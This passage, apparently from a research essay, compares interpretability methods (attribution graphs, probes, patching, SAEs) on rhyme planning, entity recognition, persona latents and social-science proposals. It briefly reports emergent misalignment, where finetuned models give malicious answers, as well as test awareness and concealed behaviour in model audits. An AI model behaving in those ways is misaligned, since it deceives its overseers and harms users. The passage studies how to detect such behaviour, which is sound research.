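The interventions supported this. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" latents, Claude changed the middle of the line as well as the end, and wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit". In another test, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a latent for "green", one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. They also added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases.

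Researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some plans, or Claude may not always plan.

### Simpler methods applied to rhymes

Several groups have since studied rhymes with methods that need no transcoder. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues, including Nanda, used difference in means. For example, they took the mean activations at one token near the end of first lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the mean for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added 1.5 times the result to the activations for a new "sick" poem.

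They tried this on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Except in the models that rhymed worst, steered lines matched the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines matched the original one. The steering also affected the words before the rhyme. The team deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It chose the new rhyme about as often as it chose the original rhyme for unsteered lines, so the rest of the second line must have been leading up to the new rhyme.

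In most models, the steering worked only at the last word of the first line. This is weaker evidence of a plan, because steering there may just change which word the model rhymes with, which would also affect a model that improvises. Only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly to steering at the line break, as Claude had.

Ma and Rui (2026) confirmed the exception in *Where's the Plan?* with linear probes and patching, which replaces a model's activations at one token with those from a different prompt. In the largest models of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. But patching in line-break activations from a poem with another rhyme redirected the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B, in 63% of lines at the best layer. The other models had the rhyme information at the line break but didn't use it there. The main patching experiment needed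 only five pairs of prompts.

The two approaches broadly agree where they have covered the same family of models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, applied transcoders to Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They require that a plan also shape the words leading up to its goal. The largest model did this in short sentences, where a latent for "accountant" made it write "an" instead of "a". On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead. Ma and Rui likewise found that no Qwen 3 model relied on the line break.

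The only direct test of both kinds of method at the line break was inconclusive. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude result in four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Steering with transcoder latents at the line break didn't redirect the rhyme in any of them. On Gemma 2 2B, patching the line break at every layer changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could be due to chance. If these models have no plan at the line break, the test can't show which method is better at finding one.

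Jacopin also found that the scoring could make steering look more effective than it was. On Gemma, adding a latent for "around" at the line break made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. Some of these lines also ended in "around" or a rhyme for it, which raised the number of such endings from 21 without steering to 38 with it. Excluding lines in which "around" appeared before the last word left 20 such endings without steering and 4 with it.

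Simple methods can therefore reveal the kind of plan that the graph revealed in Claude. But these studies came after Lindsey and colleagues published theirs, so the researchers already knew where to look. They also used different models from Claude, so nobody has yet compared an attribution graph with a simple method on a model known to plan at the line break.

### A test for the poem case

Gemma 3 27B would suit such a comparison because two groups have found that its rhymes depend on the line break. The inputs would be 300 new first lines from ten groups of rhyming words, with 100 for tuning and 200 for the final score. All methods could train on the same 1,000 finished couplets. The model would always pick its most likely next token, so each first line would have one ordinary ending.

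The task would be based on "rabbit" and "habit". Each method takes the first line and the model's ordinary second line as input. It must predict which word will replace the planned word when the planned word is suppressed at the line break, and supply the direction to subtract. The replacement word is an output of the method, so the task counts as discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense.

| Method | How it finds the replacement word | What it subtracts at the line break |
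|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | The strongest other candidate among the latents active there | The latents for the planned word |
| Linear probe | The second choice of a probe trained to predict last words | The probe's direction for the planned word |
| Logit lens | The second most likely rhyming word | The direction for the planned word in the model's vocabulary |
| Repeated sampling | The second most common ending in 50 random samples | The average activation for poems that end in the planned word, minus the average for other poems |
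| Random control | The same as repeated sampling | Random latents of the same total length |

Repeated sampling may be the hardest baseline to beat. If Claude sometimes ends the line with "habit" without any intervention, a researcher can learn that from its outputs alone. The random control measures how often an arbitrary perturbation would make the model switch to its second choice.

A method scores a point if the new line is still fluent and ends in the word the method named, and that word doesn't appear earlier in the line. The method may not add a direction for the replacement word, because that would test steering instead of discovery. Each method's strength is chosen from the same range using the 100 tuning lines.

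With 200 poems, the difference between scores of 60% and 50% is about two standard errors. With 25 poems, as in the original test, the gap would have to be 28 points to reach two standard errors. The attribution graph would pass if it beat the best rival method by at least 10 points and did so again on 200 new lines. It would also pass if it did equally well at clearly lower total cost, but this is unlikely, since Maar and colleagues note that training a transcoder takes days on an expensive processor even for a modest model. If no method beat the random control, the task would be a poor test and the result would not count.

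A loss would not refute the finding about Claude, because the evidence for it comes from the interventions. It would mean that people studying plans in other models could start with a simpler method. The test can't show whether a simple method would have led anyone to look at the line break. To find that out, investigators would have to study a behaviour that nobody has explained yet, and start without a hint.

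### Latents for familiar and unfamiliar names

In the study of familiar names that Nanda and colleagues cite in favour of SAEs, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Each latent then received a score for each of the four categories:

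score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it.

They ranked latents by their lowest score across the categories, so a latent that scored 0.9 on players but 0.2 on songs would count as 0.2. For latents that mark unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. The best latents worked across all four categories. One responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men", but not to "Michael Jordan".

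As a check, they steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the latent for unknown names made the model decline to answer almost every time, and removing that latent's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. As a control, they also steered with ten random latents at the same strength. Steering could also make the model decline a question about LeBron James, or invent a birth date for a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

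This supports the claim that the model has an internal signal for names it recognises and uses it when deciding whether to answer. It doesn't show that an SAE was the best way to find the signal. The team had already decided to look for a difference between known and unknown names and had labelled the data accordingly, so they didn't need the SAE to discover the concept, although they did discover that it spans four categories. The same labels for players, films and cities could be used to train a linear probe or compute a difference in means. Testing either on songs would show whether it generalises as well as the SAE latent does.

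An even simpler way to catch invented facts is to ask the model in a separate prompt whether it recognises the name. Until the latent outperforms both the probe and this question on the same names, its value as a detector is untested. Given how SAEs have generally performed at detecting labelled concepts, there is little reason to expect that it will.

### Persona latents and audits of new models

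OpenAI researchers made a similar pair of claims in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Emergent misalignment occurs when finetuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers compared SAE latents before and after such finetuning and found several that they linked to misaligned personas. A latent for a toxic persona controlled the behaviour most strongly, and its activity helped predict which models would become misaligned.

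Steering is the right check for the first claim. For the second, a developer needs to know whether the latent gives an earlier or more reliable warning than a good set of test questions or the plain difference between the two models' activations. Minder and colleagues got good results from that difference, but they studied other models, so the two results don't show which method is better.

Anthropic's auditors have also read SAE latents while examining new models, for example to study test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Interventions can confirm that a latent matters, but the auditors also need to know what the labels add to reading the transcripts carefully. The closest test so far, by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, found no benefit from SAEs, but it did not cover concealed behaviour.

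A better test would use past audits in which the causes of the behavior are now known. One group of auditors would get only the transcripts, a second would also get the labels of the active latents, and a third would get the transcripts with labels from an unrelated transcript. The third group is needed because a list that includes "deception" or "hiding information" can make almost any transcript look suspicious. The labels would pass if the second group identified more of the true causes than either of the other groups.

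### Proposals for health and social science

Peng and colleagues also proposed uses unrelated to explaining a language model, such as searching medical records for symptoms that predict outcomes. They argue that keywords and topic models miss much of what a text contains, while embeddings capture more but researchers can't read them. An SAE could turn an embedding into readable concepts. They hope this will narrow the gap between models that predict well and understandable theories.

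The results on hypothesis generation make this plausible for large collections. They also show that HypoGeniC and ExperiGen are the baselines to use, because HypoGeniC usually did better on small datasets and ExperiGen did better even at predicting a speaker's party from speeches in Congress. That task is close to one of the proposals, tracing how the language about immigration in Congress has changed. A suitable baseline for that proposal would be a language model that reads samples from each decade, lists the changes and then counts them in all the speeches.

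For medical records, the simplest serious baseline is to have a language model list the symptoms in each record and then run an ordinary regression on those lists. Both methods would need to predict outcomes at a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Otherwise, their scores could reflect habits specific to one hospital. For example, if a hospital's doctors call a specialist only for the sickest patients, any mention of a specialist will predict death there but may predict nothing elsewhere.

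The proposal about bail hearings is harder to test. A concept that predicts a judge's decision may not have influenced it, and researchers can't suppress a concept in a judge's mind as they can in Claude. They could give judges written cases that differ only in that concept, but this would test the hypothesis, not the method that suggested it. To compare the methods, researchers would have to test hypotheses from an SAE and from a language model in the same experiment, without telling the judges or the analysts which method produced each hypothesis.
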